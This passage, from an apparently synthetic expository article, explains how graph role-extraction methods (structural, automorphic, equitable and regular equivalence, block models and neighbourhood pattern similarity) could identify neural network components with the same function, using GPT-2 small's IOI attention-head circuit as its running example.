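# Structural equivalence and role extraction as a way to find neural network components that perform the same function

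## Neural network components and what it means for two to do the same thing

Role extraction is a family of network analysis methods that sort the nodes of a graph by how they connect to the others. Two head teachers at different schools may share no pupils or staff, but each has teachers below and an education authority above, so role extraction would group them together. A trained neural network is also made of connected parts. Training sets the strengths of the connections from data and leaves no record of what each part is for. It would be useful to know which parts do the same job, and whether a method that uses only the graph can find them.

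Whether two neural network components perform the same function depends on what counts as a component and what counts as the same function. The components researchers study most often are neurons and attention heads.

### Neurons, layers and the graph of weights

A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function $f$, the activation function:

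$$y = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The designer picks $f$, and training adjusts the weights and the bias. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons come in layers, and in the simplest networks every neuron takes its inputs from the previous layer and sends its output to the next. The weights between two layers form the weight matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of sending and receiving neurons.

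The same table describes a weighted directed graph. Each neuron is a node, and each entry is the positive or negative weight of an edge from the sending neuron to the receiving one. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, defines a network as layers of nodes that each have a bias and an activation function, with weighted edges between adjacent layers. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024) uses nearly the same construction, with weights on the edges and biases on the nodes. This construction gives distinct networks distinct graphs, so no information is lost. *TensorMutation* (2026) uses similar graphs to train a model that predicts how the weights and biases differ in altered copies of a network.

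A graph also suits the problem because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that if we swap any two units of a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and move their weights with them, the network still computes exactly the same thing. We therefore can't compare two neurons by their numbers in the layer, and have to compare what they connect to or what they output.

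### The residual stream and attention heads

Most language models are transformers, and their components are connected less directly. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call these vectors the residual stream and treat them as a shared communication channel. Each component reads from the stream and adds its result back. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model whose internals researchers have studied more thoroughly than most, each vector has 768 numbers. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons, for a total of 144 heads.

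An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. Elhage and colleagues showed that this work splits into two separable parts, each with its own matrix. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head looks. It gives a score to each pair of positions, and a function called softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies, that is, how the vector at the position it looks at becomes an addition to the stream at position $i$. Leaving out a scaling constant:

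$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad \text{output at } i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Two attention heads can attend to the same word but write quite different information about it, or attend to different words but write similar information.

Heads connect to one another only through the residual stream. Because each component simply adds its output to the stream, multiplying an earlier component's output weights by a later one's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which describe how far the later component reads what the earlier one wrote. These products are the natural edges for a graph of heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) counts 9,504 pairs of an earlier-layer and a later-layer head in GPT-2 small.

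Most newer models use grouped-query attention, which *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as several heads sharing a single set of key and value weights. A comparison of weights has to allow for this overlap, because it is there by design, whatever each head does.

### The IOI circuit

Testing a method for finding heads with the same job requires heads whose jobs are already known. The usual reference is *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small handles a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and should continue with "Mary". The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong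 one 99.3 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. A circuit is a part of the network responsible for one behaviour. The "S" in one of the class names stands for the subject, here John.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position, "went" |
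| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write down its position, a sign that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route: at the second "John", attend to "went", where the Previous Token heads left their information |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, pass that signal on, which turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
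| Name Mover | 3 | At the end, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names as the Name Movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Normally contribute little, but copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

Researchers found the heads in this table by intervening on the running network, mainly by replacing a head's activity with its activity on a sentence with other names and measuring the effect on the answer. They named the classes based on where each head attends and on follow-up tests. No clustering algorithm was used, so the classes can serve as an outside check on methods that do cluster. The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and Yamagiwa and colleagues measured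 their weight comparisons against its classes.

The original labels are somewhat uncertain for borderline heads, though. Wang and colleagues kept eight backup heads because eight passed an effect threshold of 2 percent and belonged to no other class, a choice they describe as arbitrary. When Yamagiwa and colleagues rescored the heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, they replaced one Duplicate Token head, dropped two of the four Induction heads, and added new Previous Token and Induction heads, for a total of 36 labelled heads. A clustering method that disagrees with the original labels about a borderline head is therefore not necessarily wrong.

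### Three senses of "same function"

In the strictest sense, two components do the same thing if they compute the same output from every input. Prabhakar gives an example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, with zero biases and ReLU activations throughout. Two neurons in the first hidden layer have matching incoming weights, so they always output the same value, $v$. In the next layer, one neuron puts weights 1 and 3 on these two inputs, and another puts weights 2 and 2 on them. Both receive $4v$ in total from the pair, and they match in everything else, so their outputs are always equal too. Merging each pair into a single neuron leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, as long as the merged neuron gets the sum of the pair's outgoing weights.

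Exact agreement of this kind seems uncommon in practice. Prabhakar concedes that few neurons will merge in many networks, and so relaxes the definition. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts. They add that redundancy is more likely over a narrow range of inputs, such as those of any single task.

In a looser sense, two components do the same thing if they do the same kind of job on different material. Elhage and colleagues found that ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer transformer mostly copy, meaning that they attend to an earlier token and raise the probability that the same token comes next. Some heads in models like this one partly specialise in an unusual kind of copying. The tokenizer may keep "Ralph" whole after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At the fragment "R", such a head attends back to the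 whole name and predicts "alph". It would rarely produce the same output as a general copying head on the same text, but anyone describing the model would still call both copying heads.

The count of ten copying heads rests on the share of positive eigenvalues in the matrix that maps an attended token to the output scores. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some set of tokens raises its own probability. Elhage and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Whether those heads perform the same function as a head that copies names is a matter of judgement, because it depends on how broadly the function is defined.

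A component may also count as equivalent to another if it can take over when the other is removed. The standard example is the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small. Removing all three Name Movers at once reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5 percent, because other heads made up for the loss. Before the removal, only four of the eight backups closely resembled Name Movers. Two others attended equally to both names, and the remaining two attended mainly to the repeated name, which is the wrong one. This kind of overlap may increase with model size. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how heads help to settle the meaning of ambiguous words, removing heads did about thirty times more damage in a model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million. The study offers overlapping heads in the larger model as a possible explanation.

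None of these senses implies the others. Identical neurons, for instance, do not necessarily back each other up. If one of the two neurons that receive $4v$ is deleted, the other's output stays the same, so the next layer receives less input unless the deleted neuron's outgoing weights are added to those of the remaining one. The backup heads compensate without any such adjustment, but half of them did not behave like the heads they replace.

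Two other cases in the IOI circuit are awkward for a graph method. Duplicate Token and Induction heads deliver the same position signal to the same S-Inhibition heads, but the Induction heads depend on the Previous Token heads for it. A method that requires matching sources will separate the two classes, while one that compares only targets may join them. Negative Name Movers attend to the same tokens as Name Movers but write the opposite, so they have the opposite effect on the answer. If the graph's edges record only the strength of a connection and not its sign, a method could easily put these two classes in one group.

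Whether two components do the same thing can also depend on the inputs used to compare them. Head 7 of layer 10 (counting from zero) is a Negative Name Mover on IOI sentences, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it also scores high as an induction head on repeated random text. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) notes that different tasks reuse the same heads, and examines whether changing the task alters what a shared head responds to and how its output affects later heads. The weights stay fixed between tasks, so a graph made from them gives each head one position for all tasks. A component may also have more than one function, since networks can represent more properties of the input than they have dimensions (superposition).

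### Why researchers want such groups

One reason is to have fewer things to explain. Elhage and colleagues estimate that even in a one-layer model, writing out what a single head does to every pair of vocabulary items gives a matrix of about 2.5 billion entries. Seven descriptions are easier to remember than 26 or 144. Prabhakar hopes for a similar gain in formal verification, where a smaller network with the same behaviour takes less time to check. Knowing what heads do can also save computation. Tan and colleagues identified the heads that matter most for retrieving details from long texts and kept full attention, which takes more computation, only for those. With full attention in one head out of eight, their model matched the long-text performance of a design that keeps it in one layer out of four.

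The other reason is that a label learned in one model might carry over to the next, so researchers wouldn't have to label each model from scratch. The underlying idea is the universality hypothesis, which is that models trained on similar tasks learn similar parts. The evidence is decent for some kinds of head. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from the Pythia family of language models under different input conditions share a core. Previous-token heads appear in that core far more often than expected by chance, in models of several sizes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a few heads, usually in the first or second layer, that occur in similar places in all the Llama models it covers and in two Qwen models. Removing them damages performance on many tasks and often makes the model produce repetitive or degenerate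 text.

Attention heads in the middle layers seem harder to match. Bali and colleagues trained copies of the same architecture from different random starting points, 50 copies of each small model and five of each version of GPT-2 small. They then used attention patterns to match every head to its closest counterpart in the same layer of the other copies. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best match fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, and similarity also dipped in the middle layers of other architectures. Weight decay, a training technique that keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable across copies. Attention patterns show only which tokens a head attends to, so two heads with identical patterns could still copy different things. In GPT-2 small, the Induction and S-Inhibition heads of the IOI circuit are in layers 5 to 8 of twelve, roughly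 where heads are least likely to have close counterparts in a retrained copy.

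## When two nodes of a graph count as equivalent

Role extraction began in sociology. Two people can hold the same position in society without ever meeting, and sociologists wanted to define "the same position" using only who is related to whom. Lorrain and White (1971) proposed such a definition in *Structural Equivalence of Individuals in Social Networks*. They drew people as nodes and each type of relation as a set of arrows, and left out personal attributes such as sex. They thought sociological theories often failed to separate individuals from the positions they hold.

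Later researchers found this definition too strict for most roles and loosened it in several ways. An example shows how the versions differ. Three managers have separate staffs: Ada and Ben have two people each, and Cleo has three. Drawing an arrow from each manager to each of their staff gives a graph with ten nodes and seven arrows.

### Structural equivalence

Two nodes are structurally equivalent if they have arrows from exactly the same nodes and to exactly the same nodes. If $N^-(u)$ is the set of nodes with an arrow to $u$, and $N^+(u)$ is the set of nodes that $u$ has an arrow to, then $u$ and $v$ are structurally equivalent when

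$$N^-(u) = N^-(v) \quad \text{and} \quad N^+(u) = N^+(v)$$

Lorrain and White call such people "substitutable" because swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. Ada's two staff members are structurally equivalent because each has a single arrow, from Ada. Ben's two are equivalent to each other for the same reason, as are Cleo's three. No two managers are equivalent, because they have no staff in common. The ten nodes therefore form six groups, one for each manager and one for each manager's staff.

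The definition needs a small fix for nodes that are connected to each other. In a group where everyone is friends with everyone else, each person's list of friends leaves out their own name, so no two lists are the same. *Role Assignments* (Lerner, 2005) gives a common solution, which calls two nodes equivalent if swapping them, with every other node in place, produces the same graph.

Structural equivalence is quick to compute, with a running time that grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. The procedure starts with all nodes in one group. It then takes each node in turn and splits every group into members that have an edge from that node and members that don't, then does the same for edges to that node.

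Real graphs contain few structurally equivalent nodes. Equivalent nodes share all their neighbours, so they are at most two steps apart unless they have no neighbours. Lerner expects most irregular graphs to have no equivalent pairs. Lorrain and White had already said that equivalence is rare in social networks, especially because they also counted indirect relations such as "friend of a boss". In a five-person hierarchy, one relation and its reverse combined into 21 different relations, and two people had to match on all of them to be equivalent. They therefore merged some of the relations first, so that more people would match.

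Even with perfect data, structural equivalence would miss most of what people mean by a role. Two doctors don't usually have the same patients.

### Automorphic equivalence

Ada and Ben share no staff, but only their names distinguish them in the graph. If we swap Ada with Ben and Ada's staff with Ben's, every arrow still runs from a manager to one of that manager's staff. This swap is an automorphism, a rearrangement of the nodes that leaves the edges unchanged. Two nodes are automorphically equivalent if some automorphism moves one to the other's place.

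Cleo is not equivalent to Ada or Ben, because she has three arrows and they have two each, so no rearrangement can swap her with either of them. Her staff are not equivalent to the other four staff members, because their managers are not equivalent. The four groups are therefore Ada and Ben, their four staff, Cleo, and Cleo's three staff.

*The Class of All Regular Equivalences* (Borgatti and Everett, 1989) describes automorphic equivalence as a strict form of substitutability. It compares a doctor who has 2 nurses and 5 patients with one who has 3 nurses and 11 patients. Both are doctors, but they need different amounts of office space and parking, so one could not simply replace the other.

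Automorphic equivalence depends on the whole graph, so a small change can break it. If one of Ben's staff hires an assistant, Ada and Ben are no longer equivalent, and Ada's staff no longer match Ben's, even though Ada and Ben still manage two people each. *Local, global and scale-dependent node roles* (2021) warns that a minor asymmetry far from a node can change its role. Finding the groups also takes a lot of computation. The problem is closely related to deciding whether two graphs are identical apart from their labels, and the fastest algorithm known for that in 2021 was too slow for most large graphs.

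### Equitable partitions and colour refinement

An equitable partition requires neighbour counts to match but doesn't require a rearrangement of the whole graph. A partition divides the nodes into groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$. It is equitable if, for all $i$ and $j$, every node in $C_i$ has the same number $b_{ij}$ of neighbours in $C_j$. In a directed graph, we count incoming and outgoing neighbours separately.

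A procedure called colour refinement finds the equitable partition with the fewest groups. All nodes start with the same colour. In each round, every node takes a new colour that depends on its current colour and on how many neighbours it has of each colour:

$$c_{t+1}(v) = \mathrm{hash}\big(c_t(v),\ \{\!\{\, c_t(x) : x \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\big)$$

The double braces stand for a collection in which repeats count but order doesn't, and the hash function gives each distinct combination its own colour. The procedure stops when a round splits no group.

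In the manager example, the first round separates nodes with one neighbour (the staff), two neighbours (Ada and Ben) and three neighbours (Cleo). The second round separates Cleo's three staff from the others, because Cleo now has a different colour from Ada and Ben. The third round changes nothing, leaving the same four groups that automorphic equivalence gave.

The two definitions don't always give the same groups. Take a graph with a ring of six nodes and, beside it, two separate triangles. All twelve nodes have two neighbours, so colour refinement never splits them, and they form one equitable group. But no automorphism can move a ring node to a triangle, because a triangle node's two neighbours are connected to each other and a ring node's are not. Colour refinement misses this because it doesn't track whether two routes lead to the same node. *Local, global and scale-dependent node roles*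 illustrates the problem with a pair of six-node graphs whose nodes have the same colours in every round, although their surroundings differ within two steps.

Equitable partitions preserve sums. Suppose every node holds a number, and nodes in the same group hold the same number. If each node adds up its neighbours' numbers, nodes in the same group get the same total, so the small table of $b_{ij}$ counts is enough to calculate the result. A neuron also adds up its inputs, so this definition can carry over to neural networks once weights replace the counts.

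Colour refinement also lets us choose how far to look, because after $d$ rounds a node's colour depends only on the graph within $d$ steps of it. If Ben's staff member hires an assistant, Ada and Ben still have the same colour after one round but get different colours in the second. *Local, global and scale-dependent node roles* reports experiments in which the structure within three or four steps was enough to classify nodes with high accuracy.

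However, running the procedure to the end usually produces too many groups. Lerner attributes this to irregularities in real networks, which can hide a simpler pattern. Müller and Brandes (2022), in *The evolution of roles*, trace part of the problem to such definitions being circular. Whether two nodes match depends on whether their neighbours match, so one small difference can separate nodes that are several steps away from it.

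### Regular equivalence

To group all three managers together, we have to stop counting. White and Reitz (1983), in *Graph and semigroup homomorphisms on networks of relations*, were the first to define regular equivalence precisely. A grouping is regular if any two nodes in the same group have arrows to the same groups and from the same groups, in any number. If $r(u)$ is the group of $u$, and $r(N^+(u))$ is the set of groups that $u$ has arrows to, then

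$$r(u) = r(v) \ \Rightarrow\ r(N^+(u)) = r(N^+(v)) \ \text{ and } \ r(N^-(u)) = r(N^-(v))$$

Ada, Ben and Cleo all have arrows to staff and none from anyone. Every staff member has an arrow from a manager and none to anyone. We therefore need only two groups, managers and staff.

Müller and Brandes distinguish the definitions of equivalence by which neighbours can be substituted for one another. Structural equivalence requires two nodes to have the same neighbours, while regular equivalence only requires their neighbours to have the same roles, so Cleo's staff can be substituted for Ada's.

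| Definition | What nodes in the same group must have | Groups in the manager example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Exactly the same neighbours | Six: each manager alone, and each manager's staff |
| Automorphic | A rearrangement of the graph that moves one to the other's place | Four: Ada and Ben, Cleo, the staff of Ada and Ben, Cleo's staff |
| Equitable | The same number of neighbours in every group | Four, the same as above |
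| Regular | Neighbours in the same groups, in any number | Two: managers and staff |

Each definition in the table implies the ones below it. A graph can have many equitable and regular groupings, so the last two rows give the coarsest of each, meaning the one with the fewest groups. For example, putting every node in its own group is always regular, but useless.

The coarsest regular grouping can also be useless, because it may put every node in a single group. Borgatti and Everett proved that, in a graph where every node has at least one edge, this single group is regular if and only if there are no sources (nodes without incoming arrows) and no sinks (nodes without outgoing arrows). If every node has an arrow in and an arrow out, then every node has an arrow from the group and an arrow to it, which is all the definition requires.

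This is why the manager example needs arrows. Managers are sources and staff are sinks, so they fall into different groups. Without arrows, every node would just have a neighbour, and the coarsest grouping would put all ten people together. A feedforward network avoids this problem because its inputs are sources and its outputs are sinks.

When the coarsest grouping is too coarse, the definition gives no basis for choosing among the finer ones. Some of these also combine nodes that most people would keep apart. In a ten-node graph, Borgatti and Everett measured each node's betweenness, which is how often it lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. One regular grouping put two nodes with the highest score, 20.33, in the same group as four with the lowest, 0.33. Fixing the number of groups in advance doesn't make a regular grouping easier to find. Lerner reports that deciding whether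 a graph without arrows has a regular grouping with exactly $k$ groups is NP-complete for every $k$ of two or more, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

A more practical option is to start from a grouping that one already has reason to believe and split it only where regularity requires. The result is unique and fast algorithms can find it, but its quality depends on the initial grouping.

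Under regular equivalence, equivalent nodes can have different numbers of neighbors of each type, but they must have the same types of neighbors. If one of Ben's staff hires an assistant, the staff member becomes a new type of node, with arrows both in and out. Ben then has an arrow to a type of node that Ada and Cleo have no arrow to, so the coarsest regular grouping separates him from them.

Another limitation is that a node may not fit into a single group. White and Reitz tried a stricter version of regular equivalence for networks with several types of relation, and found that it could give more than one simplest grouping for the same network. They concluded that roles can cut across one another, so it is sometimes impossible to assign each person one role. The same problem arises with attention heads that do different jobs on different tasks.

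### Block models and stochastic equivalence

A grouping is more useful with a summary of how the groups connect. In *Regular blockmodels of multiway, multimode matrices*, Borgatti and Everett (1992) use the term block model for the groups, or blocks, together with a small table called the image matrix, which shows which blocks have edges to which. For the managers and staff, the table has two rows and two columns, and the only edges it records go from managers to staff.

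The choice of equivalence determines how much a block model simplifies the graph. In Borgatti and Everett's example with ten people, structural equivalence gives six blocks and regular equivalence gives three. They regard people in a structural block as redundant copies of one another, so these blocks are good for condensing the data but poor for finding social roles.

An exact block model has no room for accidents. One missing edge, perhaps due to a mistake in the data, can be enough to split a block. Holland, Laskey and Leinhardt (1983), in *Stochastic Blockmodels*, therefore replaced fixed edges with probabilities. In their model, the chance of an edge from node $i$ to node $j$ depends only on their blocks:

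$$\Pr(\text{edge from } i \text{ to } j) = \pi_{rs} \quad \text{for } i \text{ in block } r \text{ and } j \text{ in block } s$$

All edges are independent. Two nodes are stochastically equivalent if exchanging them would not change the probability of any outcome. Structurally equivalent nodes are always stochastically equivalent, but stochastically equivalent nodes can have different edges because only their probabilities have to match. If every probability is 0 or 1, the model reduces to an exact structural block model.

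When the blocks are known, the best estimate of $\pi_{rs}$ is the share of possible edges that are present. Seven of the 21 possible edges from the three managers to the seven staff exist, so the estimate is one third. Under this model, Cleo has more staff by chance, and all three managers are equivalent.

But the model doesn't preserve the rule that each staff member in the example has exactly one manager. With three managers and a probability of one third for each arrow, a staff member would have no manager about 30 percent of the time. The model's probabilities apply to each pair of individuals, so it is a noisy version of structural equivalence, not regular equivalence. If the three teams had a hundred people each, a model with separate blocks for each team would fit far better than one with a single block for all managers and another for all staff. White and Reitz objected to earlier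 block models on similar grounds. Those models relied on the density of edges between blocks, and no setting of the density thresholds would produce regular equivalence.

### Roles and communities

Roles differ from communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves, though the two are easy to confuse. Holland and colleagues give an example of two roles that are not communities. Nine nodes are split into a group of three and a group of six, and each node is connected to every node in the other group and to none in its own. The edges could represent hostility between two rival groups of people.

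Each group is a structural equivalence class, since all its members have the same neighbours. A search for communities would not find either group, because neither has any internal edges. Communities have a high probability of edges within blocks and a low probability between them, while these groups have the reverse. A block model can represent both patterns, which makes communities one special kind of role.

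In the manager example, each of the three teams is a community that includes its own manager. Roles span the teams, so the three managers share a role despite being in different communities. *Local, global and scale-dependent node roles* points out that two nodes can share a role even if no path connects them.

Components in the same layer of a neural network usually have no edges between them. Neurons in a layer take their inputs from earlier layers, and attention heads in a layer all read the residual stream before any of them has written to it. Heads in one layer that do the same job therefore can't form a community, however similar their connections are.

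### From equivalent nodes to components with the same function

Structural equivalence best fits the sense of "same function" in which one component can replace another. Two heads that read from the same components and feed the same later ones are only possible substitutes, because an unweighted graph shows how components are connected but not what they compute. For example, the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers of the IOI circuit both write to the output but have opposite effects.

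Regular equivalence comes closer to describing components that do the same kind of job on different material. Two copying heads could be regularly equivalent even if they read from different earlier heads and feed different later ones, as long as those neighbours have matching roles. Automorphic equivalence also allows different neighbours, but it requires the entire graph structure around the two nodes to match. LibreTexts' *Positions and Roles The Idea of Equivalence (Summary)* describes it as a search for substitutable sub-structures rather than substitutable individuals. In a neural network, it would pick out whole circuits with the same structure.

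None of these definitions can establish that two components give the same output on every input, because that depends on the weights. In Prabhakar's example, two neurons matched because their different weights added up to the same total. An equitable partition can group such neurons together if it compares total weights instead of numbers of neighbours.

Regular equivalence is a looser definition, but it would still separate the Duplicate Token heads from the Induction heads in a graph of the IOI circuit, because it requires equivalent nodes to have the same roles among their sources as well as their targets.

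## How roles are extracted from a large graph

Because exact matches are rare in real graphs, practical methods look for nodes that nearly match. Marchand, Gallivan and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of the Neighborhood Pattern Similarity Measure for the Role Extraction Problem*, distinguish direct from indirect methods. A direct method searches for the block model that best fits the graph. An indirect method computes a similarity for every pair of nodes, then groups similar nodes with an ordinary clustering algorithm.

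### Searching for the best block model

Both kinds of method start from the adjacency matrix $A$, a table in which $A_{ij}$ is 1 if there is an edge from node $i$ to node $j$ and 0 otherwise. A block model assigns nodes to roles and has an image matrix $B$, which here contains only ones and zeros and is called the role matrix. Together, the assignment and $B$ predict whether each pair of nodes has an edge. The simplest measure of misfit is the number of wrong predictions.

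If we already know the assignment, we can easily find the best $B$ by entering a 1 wherever more than half of the possible edges from one role to another exist. Finding the best assignment is hard because there are too many for a program to try them all. For example, there are about $10^{118}$ ways to sort the 144 heads of GPT-2 small into seven groups. Programs instead start from many different assignments and improve each one by moving nodes between groups, but this doesn't guarantee that they find the best one.

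Even this takes a long time. *Approximate regular equivalence by partition refinement* (Squillace, Tribastone and colleagues, 2025) tested several such programs with a limit of three hours per network. On weighted networks, the programs finished only the two smallest, which had 32 and 43 nodes. On unweighted networks, one program took 24 minutes on a network with 73 nodes and ran out of time on one with 136.

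Indirect methods avoid the search, but they need a definition of similarity. The first such method for regular equivalence was White and Reitz's REGE, whose running time grows with the fifth power of the number of nodes. Many other similarity measures are possible, and what the clusters mean depends on which one is used. *Interpretable Role-Based Clustering in Multi-Layer Financial Networks* (2025) uses the same framework to find both communities and roles. Clustering nodes by how close they are in the graph gives communities, while clustering them by how similar their positions are gives roles such as core and periphery.

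### Neighbourhood pattern similarity

The similarity measure with the most complete theory is neighbourhood pattern similarity, which *Low-rank Similarity Measure for Role Model Extraction* (Browet and Van Dooren, 2013) uses to extract roles from directed graphs. Two nodes score high if they can reach many of the same nodes by following the same pattern of edges. A pattern is a sequence of steps, each following an edge forwards or backwards.

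With one step, there are only two patterns. A forward step leads to a node's targets and a backward step to its sources. The number of targets that $i$ and $j$ share is the entry $(AA^\top)_{ij}$, and the number of sources they share is $(A^\top A)_{ij}$, so the similarity from one-step patterns is

$$S_1 = AA^\top + A^\top A$$

Take five nodes, with edges from nodes 1 and 2 to nodes 3 and 4, and from nodes 3 and 4 to node 5. Nodes 1 and 2 share two targets and have no sources, so their similarity is 2. Nodes 3 and 4 share one target and two sources, which makes 3. Node 5 has two sources and shares them with no other node, so it scores 2 with itself and 0 with the rest:

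$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can read the roles {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} directly from the blocks.

There are four patterns of two steps, eight of three, and so on. To include them, we repeatedly apply the rule

$$S_{k+1} = A\,(I + \beta^2 S_k)\,A^\top + A^\top (I + \beta^2 S_k)\,A$$

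where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term $A S_k A^\top$ adds up the similarities between the targets of $i$ and the targets of $j$, and $A^\top S_k A$ does the same for their sources. Two nodes therefore gain similarity if their neighbours are similar. The number $\beta$ controls how much the longer patterns count, and $\beta = 0$ leaves only $S_1$.

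If $\beta$ is too large, the scores grow without limit. Marchand and colleagues state the exact condition for them to settle:

$$\beta^2 < \frac{1}{\rho\,(A \otimes A + A^\top \otimes A^\top)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, and $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which turns two $n \times n$ matrices into one with $n^2$ rows and columns. That matrix is too big to build for a large graph, so Browet and Van Dooren give a stricter bound that is easier to compute. It is enough to keep $\beta^2$ below $1/\rho(A + A^\top)^2$. In the five-node example, the exact limit on $\beta^2$ is about 0.224 and the stricter one is about 0.167. With $\beta^2 = 0.1$, the three blocks settle at 4, 5 and 4, and the zeros stay zero.

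Longer patterns involve neighbours of neighbours, but they don't make this a test of regular equivalence, because two nodes score above zero only if they can reach the same individual node. The three teams in the earlier example of Ada, Ben and Cleo have no edges between them, so Ada and Ben have a similarity of zero however many steps we allow. The result is the six groups of structural equivalence.

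Unlike structural equivalence, this similarity is a matter of degree. Suppose we draw the relevant part of the IOI circuit with every Previous Token head feeding every Induction head, and every Induction and Duplicate Token head feeding every S-Inhibition head. A Duplicate Token head and an Induction head then share four targets but no sources. To compare heads with different numbers of connections, we can divide their similarity by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$, which gives $4/\sqrt{4 \times 6}$, or about 0.82 out of 1. A clustering algorithm could therefore join or separate the two classes, depending on how many clusters we ask for.

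Browet and Van Dooren compare their measure with an older one that counts how many paths start or end at each node but ignores where they lead. Their test graph is a cycle of equal-sized blocks in which every node has edges to all the nodes of the next block. Every node has the same path counts, so the older measure gives all pairs of nodes the same score, while neighbourhood pattern similarity recovers every block. Browet and Van Dooren count this as a failure of the older measure. But a single role is the right answer under automorphic equivalence, because shifting every node to the next block leaves the graph unchanged, which makes all the nodes equivalent. The two measures therefore detect different kinds of role, and a user has to know which kind they want.

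### Ideal graphs

Marchand and colleagues explain why the method works by starting with graphs that have no noise. In what they call an ideal graph, all nodes with the same role are structurally equivalent, so the role matrix determines every edge:

$$A = ZBZ^\top$$

The matrix $Z$ has a row for each node and a column for each of the $q$ roles, with a 1 to mark the node's role. In the five-node example,

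$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0 \\ 1&0&0 \\ 0&1&0 \\ 0&1&0 \\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0 \\ 0&0&1 \\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we substitute $ZBZ^\top$ into the formula for $S_1$, both terms begin with $Z$ and end with $Z^\top$. The same happens in every later round, so $S_k = Z\hat{S}_kZ^\top$ for some small $q \times q$ matrix $\hat{S}_k$. The rank of a matrix is the maximum number of linearly independent rows it has, and a product can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. The similarity matrix therefore has rank at most $q$, however many nodes the graph has.

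Any such similarity matrix can be written as $VV^\top$, where $V$ has one row per node and as many columns as the matrix's rank. In an ideal graph, the form above implies that a node's row in $V$ depends only on its role. Marchand and colleagues prove that the rows form exactly $q$ groups of parallel vectors, provided that no two roles have the same connections (two roles that do should be merged into one). In the example, nodes 1 and 2 have the row $(\sqrt{2}, 0, 0)$, nodes 3 and 4 have $(0, \sqrt{3}, 0)$, and node 5 has $(0, 0, \sqrt{2})$.

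The rank can be lower than the number of roles. Marchand and colleagues give an example with one role that only receives edges, one that only sends them, and one that does both. The rows for the three roles are proportional to $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, so the rank is two, and counting independent rows would miss a role. The three directions are different, so clustering the rows by direction finds all three roles.

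Weighted graphs give the clearest reason to compare directions. Marchand and colleagues extend the theory to graphs in which each node has a strength $d_i$ and the edge from $i$ to $j$ has weight $d_id_j$. If the similarity is scaled in the same way, two nodes with the same role have rows that point in the same direction but differ in length. This class of weighted graphs is narrow, because one number per node fixes all the weights once we know which edges exist. Learned weights need not have that form.

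They also cover one special case, where the nodes fall into two groups with positive edges inside each group and negative edges between them. Nodes with the same role in opposite groups then have rows that point in exactly opposite directions. A user can merge these nodes by ignoring the signs or keep them apart by splitting the role. Keeping them apart would be safer for heads such as the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers.

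### Low-rank computation

Computing the full similarity matrix for a graph with $n$ nodes takes time proportional to $n^3$ per round. The matrix also fills up with non-zero entries, even if the graph has few edges. For a million nodes, it would have a trillion entries.

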